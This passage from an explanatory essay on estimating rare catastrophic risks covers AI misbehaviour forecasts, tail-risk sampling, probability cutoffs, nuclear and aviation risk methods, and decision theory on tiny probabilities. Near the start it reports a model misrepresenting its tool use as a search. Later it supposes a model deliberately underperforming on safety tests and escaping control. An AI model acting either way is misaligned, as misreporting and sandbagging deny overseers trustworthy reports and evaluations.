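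The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the test setting did not quite match the real one. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, but they were better for most kinds whose rates changed substantially.

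Replaying conversations will usually miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include a larger share of risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

#### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

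Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply that idea to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 1/2,000 as likely to write each harmful answer, the estimate for the original is 0.2/2,000, or 0.01%. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 5% to 10% as many samples.

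The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful question 25 times. One question about spreading xenophobia had a 0.02% chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Qwen2.5-7B, while its worst paraphrase had a 45% chance. A very low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence about what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

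Another technique estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester runs a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% that came closest to the failure, makes variations on those, and repeats the process. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million, because 0.1⁶ is 0.000001. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach, in some cases with only 200 test runs, to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. Their prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and the researchers caution that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

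These techniques can fail at very low probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some often found no examples and estimated exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. The overestimating method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, but a less biased method usually did better when the scoring treated both errors alike. A company that screens for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the overestimating method, but it should account for the bias when using the result to calculate expected harm.

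All of this research measures how often a model misbehaves, which is only one step towards harm. A forecast that a model will give useful instructions for a weapon once in 10 million queries does not include the chance that the recipient can follow them. The forecasts also depend on which prompts the tester samples from, and attackers adapt their prompts to the model. This is still the most promising of the methods here for replacing a guess about one step with a measurement, because developers can check the forecasts after release.

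### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

As an earlier example showed, a small chance that an argument is wrong can outweigh the low risk it gives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability assuming the calculation is sound. The underlying theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake.

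Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The case where the argument is right contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure.

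More precise work on the original calculation would hardly change this total. If the argument gave one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be about one in a million. A second, independent argument would help far more. If it also gives one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments are wrong is one in a million. The total then falls to about two in a billion, if the risk is still 1 in 1,000 when both are wrong. But arguments often share assumptions. If the second argument is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is wrong, the total is about one in 10 million.

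Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for this, but that one physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Even if the reasoning had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were only one in a billion, the chance of disaster through a flaw would be 10⁻¹⁸, far above Mangano's figure. Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks from the collider were larger than the official estimates, which does not mean that they were large.

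The same calculation applies to a company's argument that its model is safe. Suppose tests imply a 1 in 100 million yearly chance that the model escapes the company's control. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the tests missed something important, perhaps because the model deliberately did badly on them, in which case the yearly risk would be 1 in 200. The total yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. The company could reduce that figure most by checking whether its tests work rather than by running more of the same ones.

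The possibility of an error in an argument does not always raise the risk. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought one of 10 million lottery tickets, so his chance of winning is 1 in 10 million. Someone may have rigged the lottery, which would make this calculation wrong, but there is no reason to think they rigged it in Bob's favour. His chance of winning if the argument is wrong, P(X|not A), is therefore still 1 in 10 million, and so is his overall chance. The same reasoning applies to an AI-assisted attack on one particular hospital out of thousands, if its probability is low only because an attacker has so many other targets. It does not apply to an argument that such attacks are technically impossible, because if that argument is wrong, every hospital is at greater risk.

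This method has the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, which is that the assessor has to guess. Here the assessor must guess both P(X|not A) and P(not A). The total can never be lower than their product, so an assessor who wants to keep a risk above some cutoff can do so by choosing high enough guesses. Assessors should therefore publish both guesses with their reasons, and show how the total changes if either is ten times lower.

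### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI companies mostly avoid estimating the probability of catastrophe when they decide whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks name dangerous abilities, and the companies test for these and add safeguards when a model has them. One such ability in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is giving meaningful help to people with basic training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI can test for this ability and add safeguards without estimating how many people want to make such weapons.

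Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define levels of risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define these levels by what a model can do, but may add estimates of risk. They also agree to estimate separately how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.

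Capability thresholds are useful when estimates differ as widely as those in earlier sections. Two people who put the yearly risk of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.01% and 2% can still agree that a model needs strong safeguards if it can guide a novice through making a virus. A developer can also test for that ability before release, while nobody can check either probability.

Murray and colleagues object that company frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are a source of risk rather than the risk itself, and leave out who might attack, whom they would target and how the harm would come about. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 5%. If two novices try each year, the model adds 0.08 successes a year. If fifty try, it adds two. The model crosses the same threshold in both cases, although the added risk is 25 times as high in the second.

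Murray and colleagues also note that the tests measure abilities imperfectly, and that two abilities may be dangerous together even if neither is alarming alone. For instance, a model that can plan an attack but not write the software for it might stay below a threshold for each ability until a user connects it to a tool that supplies the missing one.

Setting the threshold also requires a view of how much risk remains just below it. If a company sets it at expert-level help because it thinks novice-level help is harmless, it has made a judgement about probability without writing it down. Murray and colleagues want companies to make that judgement explicit, with statements such as "a model that scores above this level on this test will, with 90% confidence, cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year". A company could then decide how much damage it is willing to accept and work out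 which score should trigger safeguards. The score would be easy to measure, but linking it to damage would require the same expert estimates of attackers, attempts and success rates that made the original probability hard to trust.

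## What a cutoff does to the total

A rule that hardly matters for one risk can matter a great deal for a long list of them. Suppose an assessment covers 200 independent scenarios for AI-enabled harm, each with a 0.04% chance of happening within five years, and the assessor uses a cutoff of 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability that at least one scenario happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)²⁰⁰ = 7.7%

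Every scenario is below the cutoff, so an assessor who drops all scenarios below it gets a total of zero. One who instead raises each scenario to a floor of 0.1% gets 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. A third assessor first groups the scenarios into four classes of 50, such as attacks on power, water, banks and hospitals. Each class has a probability of 1.98%, about twenty times the cutoff, so none is dropped and the total is still 7.7%.

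### How finely the list divides the risk

The three assessors agree about the probability of every scenario. Their totals differ because of how they treat low figures and how many entries they put on the list. Here is the same 7.7% risk, cut into more and more pieces:

| Entries on the list | Probability of each | Total if low entries are dropped | Total if low entries are raised to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
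| 4 | 1.98% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 0.16% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.04% | 0 | 18.1% |
| 400 | 0.02% | 0 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 0 | 86% |

The world is the same in every row of the table. No number of entries is correct, because an assessor can always split "attacks on hospitals" by country, by method or by month. An assessor can split the risks and then drop the pieces to get a low total, or apply a floor to get a high one. Philosophers have objected to negligibility cutoffs in general because the result depends on how the risks are divided.

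A total of zero for 200 ways of causing harm would look suspicious, but the mistake is harder to notice when the list also includes larger risks. With five independent scenarios of 2% each added, the true total is 16.6%. An assessor who drops the 200 small ones gets 9.6%, which looks reasonable.

Grouping works well only if the assessor allows for common causes. If the 50 scenarios in a class would always happen together, the class has a probability of 0.04% rather than 1.98%, and it stays below the cutoff.

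A more dependable rule is to apply the cutoff to the combined probability of everything the assessor leaves out. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the assessor could drop two of the 200 scenarios (0.08%) but not three (0.12%). Splitting the scenarios further would let the assessor drop more entries, but their combined probability still could not exceed 0.1%.

That rule requires estimates for the small risks, and an assessor with a reliability cutoff may not trust any of them. The assessor may still be confident that each scenario's probability is below 0.1%. The total is then between zero and 18.1% if the scenarios are independent, and at most 20% however they are related. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing either end.

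### Leaving out the largest disasters

A cutoff can remove a larger share of the expected harm than of the total probability, because the least likely events are often the largest. How much it removes depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger.

Suppose the number of deaths x in a disaster follows a power law between 10 and a billion, with a probability density proportional to x^−(1+a). A larger a means that big disasters are rarer. If a = 1, disasters with at least ten times as many deaths are about a tenth as common, and if a = 0.5 they are about a third as common. To get the expected harm from disasters between two sizes L and H, multiply each size by its density and integrate:

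∫ x · x^−(1+a) dx = ∫ x^−a dx, from L to H

For a = 1, the integral is ln(H/L), so every tenfold range of sizes contributes the same amount. There are eight such ranges between 10 and a billion, and three of them are above a million. An assessor who excludes disasters with more than a million deaths therefore removes 37.5% of the expected harm.

For a = 0.5, the integral is 2(√H − √L). The square roots of a billion, a million and 10 are about 31,623, 1,000 and 3, so the share above a million is (31,623 − 1,000)/(31,623 − 3), or about 97%. The results for these and two larger values of a are as follows:

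| a | Share of disasters above a million deaths | Share of expected harm they cause | Mean deaths per disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 330 | 97% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 37.5% | 184 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 million | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 20 |

An ordinary-looking cutoff can exclude these events. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster of this kind within five years, and a = 0.5. The chance of one that kills more than a million people is then about 0.03%. A cutoff of 0.1% would exclude disasters that large, and they account for 97% of the expected harm. If a = 2, the same cutoff would exclude almost none of the expected harm.

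Nobody knows the right value of a for AI-enabled harm. In the terrorism data that titotal discusses, the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3. If that is the exponent of the density, 1 + a, then a varied between 0.5 and 2, the full range in the table. Raising the upper limit from a billion deaths to eight billion would nearly triple the expected harm for a = 0.5, but would add only about 11% for a = 1. An estimate that includes the largest disasters therefore depends heavily on a and the upper limit, both of which are poorly known.

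### The worst event on record

Records of past disasters suggest that *a* can be close to 1 for some kinds of loss. *The Long Tail of Disaster* plots the costs of the 100 or so most expensive disasters against their rank on logarithmic axes, and the points fall nearly on a straight line with a slope close to 1. For example, the 32nd most expensive disaster cost about 1/32 as much as the most expensive one.

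In *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 1*, Etkin, Mamuji and Clarke (2018) looked at how much the few most damaging events contribute to the total for several types of disaster, and found fat tails in all of them. According to a summary of *Disaster risk analysis part 2*, the most expensive of the 100 costliest weather disasters in the United States accounts for 16% of their combined cost, and the worst of 100 explosions accounts for 17% of the deaths.

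These shares are close to what a = 1 implies. If the second-worst event is half as bad as the worst, the third a third as bad, and so on, the worst of 100 events makes up 19% of the total. With a = 0.5, the worst event would typically make up about 61%.

Some records are even more lopsided. Etkin reports in *Disasters* that the Canadian government's database had costs for 70 wildfires as of 2022, and that the 2016 Fort McMurray fire accounted for 70% of the combined cost. Without it, the average cost of a fire would be less than a third as high. An analyst studying the record in 2015 could not have learned from it how much one fire would raise the average.

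Etkin and colleagues show how much an assessor loses by ignoring the worst event that has already happened, but a probability cutoff mostly excludes events that have not happened. The true loss could be larger than 16%, since the record may not contain the worst possible event, or smaller if the worst recorded event was bad luck that will not recur for a thousand years. Storms, fires and explosions may also be a poor guide to the sizes of AI-enabled disasters.

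### How governments classify rare disasters

For Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, the question was whether governments take such events into account. They examined disaster plans for US states and Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine national or regional risk registers from other countries. Most of the plans sort hazards into a few classes of probability. Where a plan gave numbers, Mamuji and Etkin recorded its rarest class. In the count below, a plan whose rarest class is "less than 1% a year" belongs in the row for 0.1–1%:

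| Rarest class, yearly probability | US states | Canadian provinces and territories | Other registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1–1% | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–10% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In 21 of the 37 American plans, the rarest class falls in the last two rows. These plans may still include rarer hazards, but they put a disaster expected once in 50 years in the same class as one expected once in 50,000. Kansas, for instance, put everything with a yearly probability of up to 10% in its lowest class. It also gave each type of hazard a single score, so it did not score extreme floods separately from ordinary ones.

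The scoring made this worse. Kansas calculated a hazard's score as 0.45 × probability + 0.30 × severity + 0.15 × warning time + 0.10 × duration. If each item runs from 1 to 4, an unlikely disaster with the highest marks for everything else scores 2.65, which is less than the 2.8 for a very common event that is trivial and brief but comes without warning. At least 18 states similarly added probability to severity, although expected harm is their product. In Ohio, a hazard with little or no probability in the next century could not rank above 2 on a scale of 5, however much destruction it would cause.

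Mamuji and Etkin conclude that many emergency organisations systematically underestimate risk. Their survey shows that the methods can hide rare disasters, but they did not recalculate any state's total, so we don't know how large the error is. A broad lowest probability class can even exaggerate the risk from a rare hazard, because it groups a probability of 0.01% with one of 10%. Underestimation is most likely where a plan omits the extreme version of a hazard, or where the formula gives too little weight to a disaster's size.

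They also point out that expected harm doesn't distinguish steady losses from a risk of ruin. A town that loses 1% of its wealth every year can carry on indefinitely, while a town with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything has the same expected loss but may one day be unable to recover. The 37.5% and 97% calculated above don't include this extra damage.

### Lowering the cutoff until the total settles

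Nuclear engineers have a way to check whether a cutoff has removed too much. Their risk models list combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core, such as a power cut plus two broken generators. A large model has too many combinations to calculate, so the software discards those below a cutoff.

The probabilities below a cutoff can add up to more than those above it. *Can We Trust PSA?*, by Epstein and Rauzy, gives the example of a program that keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of one in a billion each and discards a million with a probability of one in 100 billion each. The first group adds up to one in a million and the second to one in 100,000, so the program reports about a tenth of the true risk. They write that most practitioners largely ignore this problem.

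Engineers check a cutoff by lowering it and seeing whether the total changes. *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs* (Choi, 2010) describes the version of this check in the American standard for these models. The analyst repeatedly makes the cutoff ten times lower and recalculates the total, and may stop when each reduction changes the total by less than the one before and the last one changes it by less than 5%.

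Even when the last change is below 5%, the total can still be missing 5% or more. In one of Choi's examples, a curve fitted to the changes implies that each tenfold reduction adds about 0.52 times as much as the one before. All the later additions together would then be 0.52 + 0.52² + 0.52³ + …, or about 1.1, times the last one. If the last step added 4%, more than 4% is still missing. Choi proposes estimating the missing amount from the fitted curve and reporting it with the total.

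Choi applied this method to models of 11 sets of Korean reactors. Four of the models used the same cutoff of one in 100 billion a year, yet the missing combinations came to roughly 1%, 2%, 12% and 13% of the calculated risk. In the other seven, with cutoffs 10 or 100 times lower, they came to about 1% or less. The same cutoff can therefore be low enough for one model and too high for another. Cepin (2005) found that models with more components need lower cutoffs than the guidance of the time recommended. *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis* (Jung, Yang and Ha, 2005) introduces other ways to estimate the probability of the combinations the software discards.

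The test can also give a false pass. Take the list with five scenarios of 2% and 200 of 0.04%:

| Cutoff | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 0.01% | 16.6% |

The total does not change between the second and third rows, so an assessor could stop there and miss the 200 smaller scenarios. This is less likely in a reactor model, where the probabilities of the combinations are spread over many orders of magnitude. A short list of AI scenarios could easily have gaps like this between its probabilities. The assessor should lower the cutoff at least one or two steps past the point where the total seems to stop changing.

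An assessor using the test for AI-enabled harm would need a model that can produce more scenarios as the cutoff falls. SaferAI, for example, could give rough probabilities to the many scenarios it left out and see how much they add to the total from its nine. This would take far less work than a full expert study of each one, and it would show whether nine scenarios are enough.

The estimates below the original cutoff would also have to be reliable enough to use, and someone with a reliability cutoff denies that they are. Nuclear guidance offers a way round this. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) lets analysts leave out a hazard if a deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that it hardly matters. For a fire in one room, the analyst might assume that it destroys all the equipment there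 and that the sprinklers fail. An assessor of AI could assume that every attempt at one kind of fraud succeeds. If the losses are still small compared with the total, the assessor can drop that fraud without knowing its real success rate.

Neither method finds a harm that nobody has listed, so a reactor model can converge even if it omits earthquakes. The estimates for the listed harms also need to be comparable. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns in *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) that a total can be misleading when engineers model some hazards realistically and others with pessimistic assumptions. An AI assessment that used pessimistic limits for biological attacks and best guesses for cyberattacks would have this problem.

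### Working down from a limit on the total

Aircraft regulators first decide how much total risk is acceptable, then divide it among the things that could go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the history of this approach in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers.

When British regulators assessed Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause a catastrophe less than once in 10 million hours. Checking this directly would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which they found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning 100 distinct ways for its systems to fail disastrously.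 Dividing the limit equally gave each condition one in a billion:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is where the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from. The limit is each condition's share of a total risk budget, not a cutoff below which risks are negligible, so it protects the total only if there are no more than the 100 conditions the budget assumes. An aircraft with 1,000 conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended risk. The FAA also accepts calculated figures up to three times the limit, so even 100 conditions could add up to three catastrophic failures per 10 million flight hours.

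Under the cutoff of 0.1%, the assessor would have ignored all 200 scenarios, but under a budget of this kind each of them is too likely. Suppose a government will accept a 1% chance that at least one of them happens over five years. Each scenario's share of that 1% is about 0.005%, so a scenario with a probability of 0.04% has eight times its share. If the assessor groups the scenarios into four classes of 50, each class's share is about 0.25%, and its probability of 1.98% is again about eight times too high. The result is the same however the assessor divides the list, as long as the budget is divided in the same way.

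An assessor can use the same arithmetic to choose a cutoff. If they can accept missing 0.1 percentage points of the total and have 200 scenarios to screen, a cutoff of 0.0005% is low enough, since 200 × 0.0005% = 0.1%. With 2,000 scenarios, the cutoff would have to be ten times lower.

The FAA does not rely on these numbers alone. It prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker says that failure is. A condition also fails the test if experience shows it can happen, even when its calculated probability is below one in a billion. Because the calculations often assume failures are independent, makers have to look for reasons why they might not be. They check what is installed close together, what a fire or a burst tyre could damage at once, and whether one design or maintenance error could affect several parts.

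The agency also does not think it is feasible to calculate how often crews or mechanics will make mistakes, so it asks for evidence that people will notice a warning and have time to act on it. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability limits because too many factors affect an evacuation, and requires particular design features instead.

To set a risk budget for AI, someone would first have to choose an acceptable total, which is a political decision. The Concorde regulators could start from the accident rate of existing aircraft, but there is no comparable rate for AI-enabled catastrophes. The budget would then have to be divided among developers as well as harms. If five companies each used the full 1%, the combined risk could be almost 5%. Some of the budget would also have to be set aside for unlisted harms and for models that anyone can download and modify.

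Proving that a scenario is within its share would be harder still. By the 3/n rule, showing that a risk is below 0.005% would take about 60,000 cases without the harm, and each case in this example is a five-year period. A developer would have to rely on tests of individual steps and on expert judgement instead.

The rule against single failures would be much easier to copy. A developer could require that no single failure, such as a missed request, a stolen password or an employee's error, be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its engineers would then have to check whether the remaining safeguards share a weakness. For example, if the same model writes the code, reviews it and monitors the result, one flaw in that model could compromise all three steps.

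## Whether a decision-maker may ignore small probabilities

An assessor whose probabilities are all accurate does not need a reliability cutoff, but may still want a negligibility cutoff for risks that seem too small to matter. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued for three centuries about whether it is rational to treat such small probabilities as zero.

### When tiny chances decide everything

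The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which works like expected harm but counts benefits as well. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game that makes this rule look foolish. In the version that philosophers now call the St Petersburg game, you flip a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are

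½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum has no limit, so anyone who maximises expected money should pay everything they own to play once, even though half of all games pay only $2. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes Bernoulli's remark that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli replied in 1738 that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. This answer works for money but is much less convincing when the prizes are lives saved, since the thousandth person rescued matters as much as the first. The game's expected value is also higher than any prize it can pay, so someone who maximizes expected value would always rather give back their winnings and play again.

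In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger promises to use magic to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the money in his wallet. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he assigns a fixed probability, however small, to the stranger being able to deliver a reward of any size, the stranger can promise a single finite reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Some philosophers answer that the credibility of the promise should fall faster than the reward grows. This may justify refusing the stranger, but it does not help when the probability of an outcome doesn't depend on anyone's promise.

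*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes a choice between donating to a malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and donating to research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so the standard rule of maximising expected value favours it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, it prefers that probability of some large enough finite benefit to the guaranteed one.

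A common defence of expected value is that it works out best in the long run, because the average result of many gambles tends towards the expected result. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles come up. If a million people each funded research like Barrett's, there would still be only a one-in-a-trillion chance that any of it succeeded.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the value, or utility, of an outcome. The usual axioms of decision theory imply such a cap. Barrett objects that a cap can rule out sensible gambles along with fanatical ones. If the research had a 90% chance of success, most people would prefer it to the charity. But a theory with a cap could still favour the charity if the world already contained so much good that 1,000 more lives would bring its value very close to the cap.

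### Cutoffs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen calls this probability discounting. Discounters still believe that the small probabilities are above zero, and ignore them only when deciding what to do. Someone who gave the stranger's story a probability of zero could never change their mind under the usual rule for learning from evidence, even after visiting the site of the magic.

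Three writers have proposed specific cutoffs. The last column shows what the St Petersburg game is worth if you ignore every prize with a probability below the cutoff:

| | Cutoff | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet, 1785 | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | $17 |
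| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About the chance of 50 tails in a row | $50 |

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people ought to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, while Nicholas Smith argues only that they may. Monton's main reason is that ignoring them gives sensible answers to the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, even when the prize is something like extra days of life, which need not lose value as they add up. He thinks no single cutoff is right for everyone and each person can choose their own within reason, though a cutoff of one half would be irrational. He admits that he has no complete theory.

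Any cutoff still allows some fanatical choices. Someone with Monton's cutoff still has to give up any certain benefit for a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of a large enough one. A cutoff as high as Buffon's rules out that choice but ignores small risks that add up. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. When Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about sequences of choices, Smith and Monton both replied that people should evaluate similar choices together. This accounts for the daily risk, but the result then depends on which choices count as similar.

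### Ignoring outcomes or ignoring the extremes

The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, removes every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff t and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and utility uᵢ, the value of an option is

Σ pᵢuᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ, counting only outcomes with pᵢ ≥ t

Tail discounting instead orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of t from each end, and takes the average of what is left. If two options tie, the one with the higher ordinary expected value wins.

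The two rules give very different results in a lottery where every outcome is improbable. Suppose there are a million tickets, ticket number k pays k dollars, and you receive one at random. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, naive discounting removes every outcome, because each has a probability of 1 in a million. This leaves nothing to average, even though you are certain to win something and will probably win a lot. Tail discounting removes the 100 lowest and the 100 highest tickets. The average of the rest is $500,000.50, the same as the ordinary expected value.

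If the top ticket paid a trillion dollars instead, the ordinary expected value would rise by about a million dollars, but the tail-discounted value would stay the same. Tail discounting therefore excludes the one extreme prize without excluding the whole lottery.

Lowering the cutoff doesn't always leave a naive discounter with outcomes to consider, as Kosonen's dart example shows. If every point on the board pays a different amount, each exact point may have zero probability of being hit, so any cutoff above zero excludes every outcome.

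Naive discounting also depends on how finely the assessor divides the outcomes, which can change a total as much as it did in the previous section. Kosonen notes that someone could list extinction by an asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 as one outcome and extinction in the following hour as another. She suggests treating equally good outcomes as the same, which prevents arbitrary splits but doesn't help with the million tickets, whose values all differ. Tail discounting avoids the problem because splitting an outcome doesn't change the order from worst to best.

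But a weakness of tail discounting is that it can still favor a donation with a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever you do. An outcome that good is then no longer in the top tail, so the extra 1 in 10¹⁸ chance from the research counts in full and the research ranks above the malaria charity, even though your donation is no more likely to make a difference than before.

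Barrett therefore leans towards what he calls difference-making discounting, which applies tail discounting to the difference an option makes compared with doing nothing. On this view, the 1% chance cancels out and the charity is again the better option.

### Choosing an option that can only be worse

An option dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. A free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars dominates having no ticket, yet a naive discounter is indifferent between the two.

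The obvious repair is to let ignored outcomes break ties, and Monton similarly proposes adding a dominance rule. Kosonen shows that tie-breaking is not enough. In her example, with an unrealistically high cutoff of 3%, the payments are:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and pays $90 more in the second column. But the chance of $100 is only 1% under A and 2% under B, so a naive discounter ignores it in both. That leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, which averages $5.05 once the chances are rescaled to total 100%. It leaves B with an even chance of $10 or nothing, which averages $5. The averages aren't tied, so the naive discounter picks A.

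Tail discounting gets this case right. With 3% removed from each end, both options average about $5.11, and B wins the tie-break.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A decision-maker might instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw. Kosonen tests this version with a random number from 1 to 100 and a cutoff of 2%. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

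A beats B, because A's 2% chance of winning is not below the cutoff and is worth $20, more than B's $10. B beats C, because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored and $10 is better than $1. But C beats A. They pay the same on number 1 and different amounts on number 2, so the two numbers are now separate states with a probability of 1% each. Both are below the cutoff and are ignored, which leaves C's $1 against A's nothing. Whichever option you choose, you prefer another one.

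Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure will either lead to fanatical choices as bad as those of the standard theory or produce preferences that go in a circle.

The versions Barrett considers fit this pattern. Tail discounting favours the long-shot research once there is a 1% chance of an equally good outcome anyway. Difference-making discounting avoids that result but can lead you in a circle, because what counts as doing nothing changes after each choice. In Barrett's example, you start with a certain $1 million, and the cutoff is just above 5%. Someone offers you $50 to accept a 95% chance of the million instead. The 5% chance of losing the million is below the cutoff, so you ignore it and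 accept. You then accept another $50 for another five-point drop, which leaves you with $100 and a 90% chance of the million. Finally, someone offers to restore the certain million if you return the $100. You accept, because the ten-point gain is above the cutoff. If each trade carried a small fee, you would have paid three fees to return to where you began.

Barrett acknowledges this drawback and says some people may prefer tail discounting because of it. Cibinel's dilemma is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants one rule to capture every intuition against fanaticism, but less serious for someone willing to accept a few fanatical choices.

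### Paying for what was free

A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain. Many philosophers take vulnerability to one as a sign that a person's preferences are irrational. Tail discounting avoids the circle above but is vulnerable to a different money pump.

Barrett describes two boxes that have a 10% chance of both being winners and are otherwise both losers. If they are winners, the safe box holds $1,000 and the risky box has an even chance of holding $1 million or nothing. If they are losers, the safe box holds $10 and the risky box $20. With a cutoff just above 5%, a tail discounter ignores the 5% chance of $1 million and values the risky box at $20. The safe box is worth $109, so the person pays a small fee for it. Then they learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the chance of $1 million is now 50%, which is too high to ignore. If they aren't,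 the risky box holds $10 more than the safe one. Either way, the person pays again to switch to the risky box, which they could have taken for free at the start.

Looking ahead does not solve the problem, because someone who foresees that they will later want the risky box may pay to take the safe box before the news arrives.

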